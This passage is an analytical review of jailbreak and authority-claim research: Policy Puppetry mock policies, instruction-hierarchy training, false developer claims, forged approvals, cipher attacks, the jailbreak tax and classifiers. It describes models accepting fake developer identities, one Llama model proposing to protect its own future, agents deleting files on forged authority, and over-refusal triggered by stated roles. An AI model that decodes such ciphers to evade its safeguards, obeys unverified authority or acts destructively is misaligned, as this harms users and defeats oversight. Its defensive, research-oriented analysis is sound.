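HiddenLayer also had a commercial reason to make the problem sound general. Its announcement concludes that language models can't monitor themselves for dangerous content and need additional security tools, and it names the company's own platform as an example. This doesn't make the results false, and others could test the published template, but it is a reason to want independent evidence. The press coverage supplied little. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to 'Policy Puppetry' Prompt Injection Attack* repeated HiddenLayer's claims without testing them or including comment from the companies whose models were affected. HiddenLayer lists the article in its newsroom.

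### An independent test

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, tested the published template on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight reasoning models that OpenAI released about four months after the announcement. The researchers used five sets of harmful requests, 1,883 in all, and ran the test three times. They scored each reply in four ways and averaged the resulting success rates:

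| Set of requests | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| CatQA | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| AdvBench | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| JBB-Behaviors | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| HarmBench | 28.5% | 28.9% |

The researchers describe the attack's success rates as below 10%, which doesn't account for the HarmBench results. The rates also varied with the judging method. On the StrongREJECT requests, for example, gpt-oss-120b's rate was 4.8% by keyword matching and 0.3% by one of the classifiers. In a small manual check, five people rated the harmfulness of a sample of gpt-oss-20b's replies, and the average for Policy Puppetry was zero.

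These results contradict the idea that the template works on any model without changes, but they don't refute HiddenLayer's table. The table includes neither gpt-oss model, and HiddenLayer had already said in its announcement that reasoning models needed a modified prompt. OpenAI also had time to train the new models against the template, which was public. Because the template specifies leetspeak for part of the answer, automated judges may have missed some harmful replies.

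Three smaller reasoning models resisted less well. Chen and colleagues report average harm scores from 0 (a refusal or a harmless answer) to 100 (an extremely specific and harmful one). Depending on the set of requests, the scores were 16 to 24 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 22 to 33 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 38 to 41 for a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They give no scores for plain requests to these models, so it isn't clear how much the attack raised them.

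### How developers train an instruction hierarchy

McCauley and colleagues presented Policy Puppetry as the first attack to work against almost all leading models since developers introduced the instruction hierarchy, a defence that trains models to rank instructions by source. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had proposed it a year earlier in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full privileges. Their ranking had no separate level for developer messages, but OpenAI added one later.

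Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the most trusted. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If the system message requires Spanish and the user asks for a poem about a cat, writing the poem in Spanish satisfies both instructions, so the model should do that. If the user instead demands a reply in English, no response satisfies both, so the model should disregard the demand.

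Wallace and colleagues built training examples for each of these cases. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy. They trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In one example, the system message contains an instruction to list the main verbs in a text, and the text is an announcement that the model is now a greeting bot and must output a greeting. The correct answer is a list of the verbs in that announcement. If ignoring the lower-ranked instruction left nothing to answer, they trained the model to refuse. The compatible examples are essential because a model trained only on conflicts could learn to ignore users altogether.

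The researchers applied this method to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared the result with a version fine-tuned without the hierarchy examples. They report that robustness improved by up to 63% on their main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks. Training also worked much better than describing the hierarchy in the system prompt. However, the model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

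The improvement on jailbreaks is hard to attribute to the hierarchy. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers placed the jailbreak prompts in the system message, the most trusted position, where the hierarchy gives a model no reason to reject them. The model may instead have learned to refuse anything that looked like an attack, which would also explain the extra refusals.

### How well newer models keep to the ranking

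Guo and colleagues used a stricter method to train GPT-5 mini, a small version of GPT-5. Each task has a rule in a trusted message, such as a requirement to include the word "kiwi", and a gap for a less trusted message. A second model fills the gap with an attack, tries it on the current version of GPT-5 mini and revises it several times. A short program then checks whether the answer obeys the rule, and GPT-5 mini earns a reward if it does. This avoids the errors of automated judges, but the researchers had to leave jailbreaks out of the training data because no simple program can tell whether an answer is harmful.

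Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model also did better in the test closest to Policy Puppetry, an attack it hadn't seen in training in which the user's message contains a fake system message that hands authority to the attacker. The researchers then paid 127 people to try by hand to make the model break its rules, with bounties for success. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). A second check on the model's answers reduced the success rate to 7.1%. The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%.

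Other researchers are working on the training data. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that runs two conflicting text-processing instructions as programs to produce an exact right answer and an exact wrong answer for each training example. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a five-level hierarchy, on the grounds that no published method had trained more than three or four levels.

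HiddenLayer's later study, *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), is much better documented. It tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios, five times each. Every scenario has a stated rule for passing or failing, and some contain no conflict and serve as controls. The researchers also checked their automated judges against 300 human labels. When the user contradicted the system prompt, models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. When text returned by a tool contradicted the user, they followed the user 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

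The study also measured the effect of formatting. In the tool scenarios, the researchers added a conflicting instruction first as plain text, then with formatting meant to make it look separate from the surrounding data. With the formatting, average compliance with the user's real instructions fell from 75.4% to 69.6%. This is better evidence about format than anything in the 2025 announcement, because the researchers changed only the formatting. The effect was fairly small and varied between models. Claude Opus 4.6 never followed the injected instruction either way, while Grok 4.20 resisted better with the formatting (60.6%) than without it (50.6%). Unlike in Policy Puppetry, the injected instructions came from a tool and were mostly for harmless things, so the results show how well models rank instructions but are weak evidence of how often a mock policy defeats safety training.

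*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found similar variation among eight models. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the source of an instruction made no difference. Llama 3.1 8B usually sided with the user, but the researchers could still tell from its internal activity which side would win. By adjusting that activity, they raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. They tested only four conflicts, all about matters such as formatting and word choice, so the result may not apply to safety rules. In the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave more weight to the system prompt.

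### Why the hierarchy does little against ciphers

Hierarchy training covers mock policies written by users. However official such a policy looks, it arrives in the user's message, so the model should ignore any part that contradicts the system or developer message. The same training applies when users simply claim to hold a special position. It works only if the model keeps track of where text came from. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly recognise familiar attacks instead, in which case a new format could still get through.

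A cipher involves no claim of authority. Users are allowed to write in Base64, and a harmful request in Base64 might not conflict with any earlier instruction. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that many jailbreaks involve no such conflict. In those cases, a model following the hierarchy should do as the user asks, and any refusal has to come from safety training, which may not cover the cipher.

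A developer can create the missing conflict by writing safety rules into the system prompt. When Guo and colleagues did this, their hierarchy training cut the rate of unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% and left the model about as helpful. But the model still has to detect the conflict. If a system prompt forbids the word "cat" and a user asks for the meaning of "Y2F0", which is "cat" in Base64, the model can detect the conflict only by decoding the string.

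Explicit rules in the system prompt may help. *IH-Benchmark* strengthened some system prompts with clauses about encodings and about attempts to override the rules, and average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. It added these clauses together, so the result doesn't show how much those about encodings contributed. Against Policy Puppetry, the hierarchy gives a model grounds to disregard the mock policy, but the model still has to recognise a harmful request written in leetspeak within a fictional scene.

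## Users who claim to be the model's developer

A Policy Puppetry prompt implies authority through its format, but users can also claim authority directly, for example by saying they developed the model. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tested this claim on ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2. All five models rejected the claim when it was made on its own.

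The researchers then asked the models to check the claim by writing ten questions that would distinguish one of their developers from an ordinary user. Claude declined because it had no reliable information to check the answers against. ChatGPT asked questions and assessed the answers, but maintained that they could show only knowledge, not identity. Some of Qwen's and Mistral's questions were about supposedly secret matters, such as undisclosed training data. The researchers answered in detail, combining public documentation with general engineering knowledge, and both models returned the verdict "Verified". Qwen welcomed the user back and offered to help with the codebase.

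The conversation with Llama was longer and began with requests about its architecture. Llama gave no formal verdict, but it called the user its original developer after grading the answers to its own ten questions. It later proposed working with the user to protect its future.

### A test with no answer key

A website checks a password against something it stored when the user signed up, but the models had no comparable record. In the conversations with Qwen, Mistral and Llama, each model wrote the questions, decided what counted as a good answer, graded the answers and judged the user's identity. Asking harder questions doesn't solve this, because anyone can look up a public answer, and the model probably doesn't know a secret one and can only judge whether the reply sounds plausible.

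Even a quiz with an answer key would be weak evidence. By Bayes' rule,

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | developer) / P(pass | someone else)

Suppose that one in a thousand people who make this claim is telling the truth, that every developer passes and that one in ten other people does too. A pass then raises the chance that the user is a developer from 0.1% to about 1%. (The numbers are invented, and one in ten may be too low for people who can ask another chatbot for the answers.)

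Abbas and Xu's evidence is limited. They report one outcome per model, with no repeats, and don't say which versions of ChatGPT and Claude they used. Each model generated its own questions, so the answers differed too. They also don't describe any conversation in which the user gave wrong or vague answers, so it isn't clear whether Qwen and Mistral were checking the answers or would have accepted anyone. The study shows that a model's own questions can lead it to accept a false identity, but not how often this happens.

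### Believing a claim and acting on it

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorization, which determines what that person may do. Abbas and Xu argue that the models failed at authentication but not at authorization. They asked Qwen and Mistral whether the "Verified" label changed anything, such as access to private information, the use of tools or the rules for refusing. Both models replied that it gave the user no new privileges.

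The distinction is sound, but what a model outputs about its own permissions is weak evidence for it. For example, after Llama accepted the user as its developer, its output included claims that it could see its own settings, including a context allocation of 512 tokens, and the infrastructure it ran on. It described cloud servers, but it was running on a Windows computer. Abbas and Xu treat these statements as unsupported claims, not leaked secrets.

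Abbas and Xu asked Llama for server names, internal network addresses and API keys (passwords that programs use), and it refused every request. But the model was running on someone's own computer, so it probably had no such secrets to reveal. A stronger test would send requests that safety training covers, before and after the model accepts the false identity, and compare the refusal rates. Abbas and Xu report no such comparison, so their study doesn't show whether the false identity would work as a jailbreak.

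False authentication could do more damage in an application that acts on the model's verdict. For example, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) might summarise a conversation and note that the user is a verified developer. A later step might then treat the note as fact and grant access. Abbas and Xu didn't observe this, but they recommend that applications store each role in fields that the model can't change, along with its issuer, reliability and expiry time.

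### The same request with and without the claim

In June 2026, Kulkarni and Tawade named the broader problem the "authorization verification gap" in *Unverifiable Identity Claims as a Structural Vulnerability in LLMs*. As Abbas and Xu summarise it, safety-trained models can change their behaviour in response to claims of identity or permission that they cannot check. Researchers measure this change by sending the same request with and without the claim.

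Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, did this with models that review requests such as refunds and insurance claims. They used 130 requests that clearly had to be denied under the written rules because each lacked one required item on a sheet of verified facts. Each request came with a note from the customer, which the prompt labelled as unverified. The note was written either as small talk about filling in the form or as if by a supervisor who had already approved the request. The table shows the share of requests that the models wrongly approved.

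| Model | Reasoning | Small talk | Forged approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | off | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | on | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | off | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | on | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | off | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | on | 0% | 0% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | off | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | on | 9.5% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | on | 0% | 0% |

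The forged approval clearly helped the customer with only one model, Seed-2.0-Mini, and only when that model reasoned before answering. When DeepSeek ran without reasoning, the forged approval made it less likely to approve. Invented facts, such as a claim that the customer was sending the missing proof of purchase, worked better than an invented supervisor. They raised wrong approvals by 6 to 22 percentage points on all four models that ran without reasoning.

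The timing of a false claim also mattered. Yao and colleagues put the same invented fact either in the original request or in a separate message after the reviewer had replied "Noted." Sending it separately increased approvals in six of seven settings, by up to 43 points. They didn't try the forged approval this way, but the result suggests that tests that put a false claim only in the first message may underestimate its effect.

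In Leong's *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), the claim of authority came from a record in an agent's memory, which makes the attack a prompt injection. The record contained an instruction to delete files, and another record contained an instruction to keep them. When the first record had a header with a claim of official authority, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to delete the files in every trial. Without the header, they did so in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, respectively. Anthropic's models never tried to delete the files in more than 2,400 trials with the header.

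But in a later test on ten models, a casual request from a colleague who gave a reason but claimed no authority led every model to attempt the deletion in at least 71 of 150 trials. Six of the ten, including both Claude models, obeyed the colleague more often than a forged official notice. The comparison is imperfect, because the notice gave no such reason and Leong ran the two tests on different days.

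Leong also corrected an earlier finding that GPT-4.1-mini nearly always recognised the forgery and deleted the files anyway. The keyword search behind that finding had counted replies in which the model found no sign of forgery as cases of recognition. In a new run, Leong told the models to analyse the record first, and they made 509 deletions. Two automated judges agreed that the model had expressed doubt before only 25 of them.

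### When an honest claim backfires

A true statement about the user's role can make a model less helpful. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, sent four small open-weight models 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive topics such as violence and crime. They then added a sentence that presented the user as a defence lawyer or as legal counsel at a supreme court. For comparison, they also tried a short jailbreak that told the model to ignore its restrictions. These are the refusal rates in English:

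| Model | No role | Defence lawyer | Supreme court | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Gemma and Apertus refused the lawyers more often than they refused the jailbreak. The researchers describe increases in refusals of 2 to 20 times, but in English the overall increases for Llama, Gemma and Apertus were between 1.4 and 2.6 times. The largest increases were in French, where the supreme-court sentence raised Apertus's refusal rate from 1.4% to 25.1%. When the task was to extract information from real Swiss court judgments in English, the same sentence raised Llama's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0%, while Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing with or without it. The researchers didn't test an irrelevant occupation,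 so part of the effect may come from adding any formal introduction.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) together refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned permission or the competition and 11.6% of the others.

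Because the two groups of requests may have differed in other ways, the researchers removed the claims of permission and tried the same tasks again. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. If they rewrote only the refused requests, as their description suggests, the rate could not have risen, and some of the drop could be due to chance. They suggest that a justification may signal that a request is sensitive, or that the models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, but they didn't test either explanation.

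Other studies also found that the effect depends on the model and the claim. In *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), a false claim of professional authority made Qwen much more willing to answer risky questions about eating disorders, while Gemma still mostly refused. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) found that the prestige of the user's stated occupation predicted how safely models responded to requests for help with illegal acts.

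### A small Llama model as gatekeeper

Even when a model has the user's correct role, it may misapply that role's permissions. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, fine-tuned small models to enforce permissions in imaginary organisations with 20 roles. Each prompt began with the user's role. Managers could ask anything their subordinates could, but not the reverse.

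When one of the models, Llama 3.2 3B, only had to decide whether to grant access, it wrongly granted 20.0% of unauthorised requests and wrongly denied 6.0% of authorised ones. When it had to answer the request or refuse, these error rates rose to 26.7% and 16.7%.

These results come from the study's more artificial dataset. The researchers had an algorithm group existing questions by similarity and assigned the groups to roles, so the model had to infer a rather arbitrary policy from examples. A real policy might be easier to learn. But an organisation that already has a list of permissions can use a program to look them up instead of a model to infer them. The role was plain text in the prompt, so anyone who could edit that line could change the role.

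*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura et al., 2026) tested models that write database queries and must respect each role's permissions. Longer and more complex policies made every system less reliable. A second step that checked the query against the policy reduced the number of wrongly granted requests.

### Permissions outside the model

The usual remedy is to use ordinary software to verify who the user is and what they may do. The user logs in, the application records which account they are using, and each tool checks that account's permissions before it acts.

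Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, prove that a model can't reliably do this job by itself. Their argument applies directly to claims of identity. If a real developer and an impostor send exactly the same text, a fixed rule based only on the text must treat them alike, so it either accepts the impostor or rejects the developer. Telling them apart requires knowing who sent the text, and that information has to come from outside the text.

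Conflux, their proposed system, applies this to agents that combine information from several people. It keeps a record of everyone whose information influenced a proposed action, and it allows the action only if all of them have permission for it. In symbols, if D is the set of people who influenced action a, and P(u, a) means that person u may perform it, then

allow a only if P(u, a) holds for every u in D

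In the researchers' example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status from a report by Ben. Both people have influenced the update, so both need permission to make it. If Ben doesn't have permission, Conflux blocks the update, even though Ava could have made it by hand. Reading more people's documents can only reduce what an agent is allowed to do, so it might have to act before reading certain documents.

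Under this rule, a user who convinced the model that they were its developer would gain no new powers, because Conflux checks the permissions of the user's account and ignores the model's opinion. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action can exceed anyone's permissions if five assumptions hold:

- Every action that has an outside effect goes through the check.
- The system records everyone who influenced the model's proposal, including anyone who affected which messages reached it.
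- The software applies the rule correctly.
- The action that runs is the one that the software checked, under permissions that are still current.
- The set of people involved is known and isn't empty.

They consider the second assumption the most open to dispute. For instance, an attacker who controls a message relay could pass on one message from a trusted person and withhold another that contradicts it. The record would name the trusted person but not the attacker. Conflux also assumes that identities are genuine, so it doesn't protect against someone who logs in with a stolen password.

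The researchers tested Conflux on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, but the tests only involved reading data, so they didn't show it stopping a harmful action. The researchers also don't claim that an agent would remain useful under the rule, which can block legitimate work. Their proof leaves out messages, so it doesn't cover an ordinary jailbreak, where the harm lies in what the model writes.

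Leong tested a simpler system of this kind, which requires digitally signed records and limits each permission to particular files. It rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, reused or unsigned, as its design guarantees. But when the attacker held a valid permission, the agent deleted files covered by that permission in 31 of 42 trials, because the software could check only whether the permission was real and not whether the deletion was a good idea.

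### The cost of ignoring every claim

A chat model can't check who its users are, but many of their claims about themselves are true and relevant. A nurse who asks about a drug interaction may need a different answer from a worried parent. Training the model to ignore all such claims could add to unnecessary refusals, which already seem to be common. In a survey of 95 people for *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), 66.3% said a model had refused a request they considered legitimate.

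One way to describe the trade-off is that a model should answer if

pB > (1 − p)H

where p is the share of people sending that message who have a legitimate purpose, B is the benefit of answering one of them and H is the harm from answering one of the others. When H is small, the model can take a stated role at face value. When H is large, the claim would have to raise p a great deal, and it can't do so for long, because attackers can copy any wording that works. A role that someone has verified is harder to copy.

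Abbas and Xu suggest that applications give the model the user's authenticated role as data that neither the user nor the model can alter. A developer could put this role in the system prompt, which a model trained on an instruction hierarchy should prioritize over the user's messages.

Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the placement matters. They added an instruction to the system prompt that everything the customer writes is unverified. With this instruction, three of the four model families approved at most 5.2% of requests when customers replied to a denial with an invented fact. But the instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less likely to approve requests supported by genuine evidence. Without reasoning, its approval rate fell from 86.2% to 76.7% when the verified fact sheet confirmed the missing item. With reasoning, the rate fell from 97.0% to 75.0% when the confirmation arrived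 in the user's turn as an update to the fact sheet.

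## Cipher attacks on the frontier models of 2025 and 2026

Most cipher studies from 2023 to 2025 counted how often models complied with encoded requests and provided less information about how good the answers were. A model that has to decode a question letter by letter, and perhaps encode its reply too, may make mistakes that it wouldn't make in plain English. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured this loss of accuracy on five Claude models, using 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which were ciphers.

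### The jailbreak tax

The jailbreak tax is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak. If A₀ is its accuracy on questions asked plainly, and A is its accuracy on the same questions under the jailbreak, then

tax = 1 − A/A₀

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in plain English and 60 in Morse code. It has lost 20 of its 80 correct answers, so the tax is 25%. (These numbers are invented.)

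The measure comes from Nikolić and colleagues, who in 2025 compared jailbroken models with versions without safety training. According to Zhu and colleagues, the tax ranged from almost nothing to over 90%, depending on the attack. Nikolić's team tested Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it was unclear whether stronger models would lose as much.

Zhu and colleagues took most of their 28 jailbreaks from people who had attacked real safeguards, either for Anthropic's bug bounty or as testers at government institutes in Britain and the United States. The rest came from published research. The ciphers ranged from Base64 and Morse code to invented ones that replace each letter with a word. Many of the jailbreaks targeted safeguards against biological weapons, so the researchers tested them on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. These harmless questions stand in for dangerous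 requests. Each has a known answer, and models are unlikely to refuse it.

The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question, such as requesting an explanation first, and kept the best score for each jailbreak on each set of questions. They did the same for the plain questions. No single way was best more than about a fifth of the time, so a study that used only one would have underestimated what an attacker could get.

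The table shows accuracy on two of the five sets, first for plain questions and then averaged over the 28 jailbreaks. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps of reasoning, while WMDP Bio mostly tests recall. The last column averages the tax over all five sets. Zhu and colleagues report the first and last of these averages, and the other four were calculated from their accuracy figures.

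| Model | GPQA Diamond, plain / jailbroken | WMDP Bio, plain / jailbroken | Average tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% / 39.1% | 82.2% / 55.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% / 51.4% | 85.5% / 73.8% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% / 56.6% | 86.4% / 77.8% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% / 68.5% | 88.5% / 82.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% / 70.9% | 88.7% / 83.5% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% / 87.3% | 89.9% / 87.8% | 7.7% |

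The jailbreak tax falls steadily as the models get stronger. Stronger models are also more capable in absolute terms after a jailbreak. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking did better on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did on plain questions.

The 33.1% for Haiku and the 7.7% for Opus 4.6 are not a comparison of the models alone, because only Opus 4.6 could reason at length before answering. Without that option, its figure was 11.4%, so most of the difference comes from the model and a smaller part from the extra reasoning.

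Multiple-choice questions also make the tax look smaller than it is, especially for weak models. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that can't decode a question will still guess right about a quarter of the time. Such guessing wouldn't help an attacker who needs an open-ended answer. If we subtract 25 points from both accuracies before calculating the tax on GPQA Diamond, Haiku's loss rises from 39.5% to about 64%, but the loss for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking rises only from 5.5% to about 8%.

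### Decoding, length and reasoning

The jailbreak tax, or loss of performance, depends heavily on whether the model can read the cipher. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.793 between successful decoding and correct answers in GPQA transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Jailbreaks without a cipher lowered performance only slightly on every model stronger than Haiku.

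Part of this correlation may arise because stronger models are better at both decoding and science. The results for individual ciphers are more convincing. Leetspeak, Base64 and Morse code barely lowered the strongest models' scores, while a handful of more elaborate ciphers still lowered every model's scores substantially. The same model answered the same questions much better in one cipher than in another, which would be hard to explain if decoding were not a large part of the problem.

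The tax also rose with the number of tokens a jailbreak added (a rank correlation of 0.69), and this held among the ciphers alone (0.59). A cipher that replaces each letter with a word, for example, turns "cat" into three words and a long question into many pages. After allowing for length, the researchers found no clear effect from how unusual the text was.

The tax was higher on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need recall, averaging 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio across the models. The researchers estimated how much reasoning each set requires by comparing accuracy with and without a chance to reason. The difference was 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 1 point on WMDP Bio. For the three strongest models, sets with a larger difference generally had a higher tax. Haiku 4.5 did not show this pattern, probably because it often failed to decode the question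 and so never reasoned about it.

The researchers call this pattern only suggestive because it rests on five sets of questions that also differ in other ways. One set, on planning DNA cloning, accounts for almost two thirds of the average tax for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, which lost 24.5% there and at most 6.3% on any other set. Cloning questions require reasoning, but they are also very long, and the typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to them. The accuracies are also consistent with the set having only 33 questions, which would make each question worth three percentage points.

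Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling a complicated jailbreak uses capacity that a model needs for multi-step reasoning, and that small errors then build up, but they didn't test this. Guo, Sleight and Roger's 2025 study, which they cite, found that models could translate a cipher accurately but still reasoned badly when they had to write the reasoning itself in cipher. This may be why extended thinking reduced the jailbreak tax. A model that can think in plain English only has to decode the question at the start and, for some jailbreaks, encode the answer at the end.

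The researchers also tested longer tasks, using an agent built on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. Under nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, its average score fell by 40.0%. Morse code, which strong models handled well in the question sets, lowered the score by 60.7%, while ROT13 lowered it by only 1.7%. These results are preliminary because the agent often reverted to plain text. Depending on the cipher, it used the encoding in 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns.

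### Why a low tax does not mean an easy jailbreak

The jailbreak tax measures how useful a model remains after a jailbreak, not how often the jailbreak works. Zhu and colleagues asked questions that models would have answered anyway, and they note that most of their jailbreaks do not defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. An attacker needs both things, so

rate of useful answers = b × A

where b is the share of requests that get past the model's refusals and any classifier, and A is the accuracy of the answers that do.

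Suppose that a strong model answers with 87% accuracy in some cipher but only 1% of harmful requests get through. The attacker gets a correct answer 0.9% of the time. A weaker model with 39% accuracy that lets through 30% of requests gives a correct answer almost 12% of the time, although its tax is much higher. (The values of b are invented.)

The formula also assumes that a model is equally accurate on harmful and harmless questions, and Zhu and colleagues make a similar assumption. This may be wrong, because a model that partly recognises a dangerous request could leave out details or add warnings, which would make its answers less useful than expected from the benchmark scores.

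Developers sometimes publish a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. In making that argument, they could once assume that a jailbroken model would be too confused to give much help. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on this assumption, and their results support the recommendation for simple ciphers on strong models. For elaborate ciphers and long tasks, the loss in performance is still large, but it has shrunk with each stronger model.

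### A new alphabet explained in conversation

Random letter substitution failed in CipherChat because the models of 2023 couldn't learn a new alphabet from a prompt. Researchers from Berkeley and MIT got around this in 2024 by fine-tuning models on encoded conversations, which required access to a provider's training service. In 2026, Thomas Rivasseau of McGill University showed in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that newer models need no extra training to follow an arbitrary substitution that a user explains in ordinary conversation.

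In a substitution cipher where c becomes m, a becomes q and t becomes e, "cat" becomes "mqe". There are 26! ways to rearrange the alphabet, or about 4 × 10^26, so a developer can't train a model to refuse requests written in each one.

Rivasseau reports success rates over five samples per model:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80%, with little detail |
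| GPT-5.5 | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0%, gibberish |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0%, vague or gibberish |
| GPT-4.1 | 0%, unrelated or gibberish |

The last three are older or smaller models. They didn't refuse the requests, but their replies became incoherent after a few words. Like GPT-3.5 Turbo with Base64 in 2023, they were safe only because they couldn't use the cipher.

Five samples are enough to show that an attack is possible but not how reliable it is. An attack that works half the time would succeed on all five about 3% of the time, and the difference between 80% and 20% is only three replies. The standard for success also seems lenient. In the published example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model gives a short, generic list and then starts to refuse. Rivasseau describes that result as a proof of concept. The GPT-5.5 rate rose to 100% when he combined the cipher with another known jailbreak,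 but on a different request.

The models refused when a cipher changed only a few letters, but complied beyond some point. Rivasseau argues that a sufficiently difficult form of communication falls outside a model's safety training but leaves its general habit of helping intact. This explanation resembles mismatched generalization but adds that the difficulty itself matters. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, because the attack on Claude Sonnet 4 became fully reliable at about the point where the cipher disguised the most incriminating word. Gemini 3 Flash needed a harder cipher than that, which fits Rivasseau's explanation better.

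Rivasseau ran all these tests with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the models translated the request into plain English before answering, and he acknowledges that the attack then did not get past their safety training. His results therefore apply to developer interfaces that let users turn reasoning off. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was the first Claude model to return an error when a user tried to turn it off. He expects that model and its successors to be mostly immune to this version of the attack.

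### How much a classifier can see

Rivasseau also claims that the attack evades safety classifiers because encoded conversations look like nonsense to them and they let through whatever they don't recognise. His evidence is that no classifier stopped his exchanges, but he didn't measure how often classifiers block encoded requests. His clearest success on a Claude model was with Sonnet 4, which Zhu and colleagues don't include among the models that Anthropic protects with its Constitutional Classifiers. These classifiers enforce a written set of rules about dangerous content. Sonnet 4.5 has that protection, but the published request concerned explosives and the classifier in Anthropic's test covered biology, so it may not have been meant to block that request.

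Anthropic's own test had different results. Zhu and colleagues used each jailbreak to put 25 harmful biology requests to the three protected models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, then ran the latest classifier on each request and reply. For most of the jailbreaks, the classifier blocked nearly every exchange. Complex ciphers got between 52% and 92% of exchanges through, but they also lowered the model's accuracy by about a third. A prompt without a cipher, built around a fictional official exercise, did better on two of the models, getting 84% of exchanges past the classifier and reducing accuracy by 10% to 14%.

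The rates at which ciphers got past the classifier are upper limits on the rates of successful attacks, because the researchers counted every exchange that the classifier didn't block. That would include exchanges in which the model refused or replied with gibberish. There were 25 requests, so each one changes a rate by four percentage points.

However, the test probably overstates how well the classifier works. Many of the jailbreaks had reached Anthropic through its bug bounty, so the company had a chance to train the classifier on them or on similar attacks. The results show that a classifier can catch many known ciphers, but they are weaker evidence that it would catch a new one.

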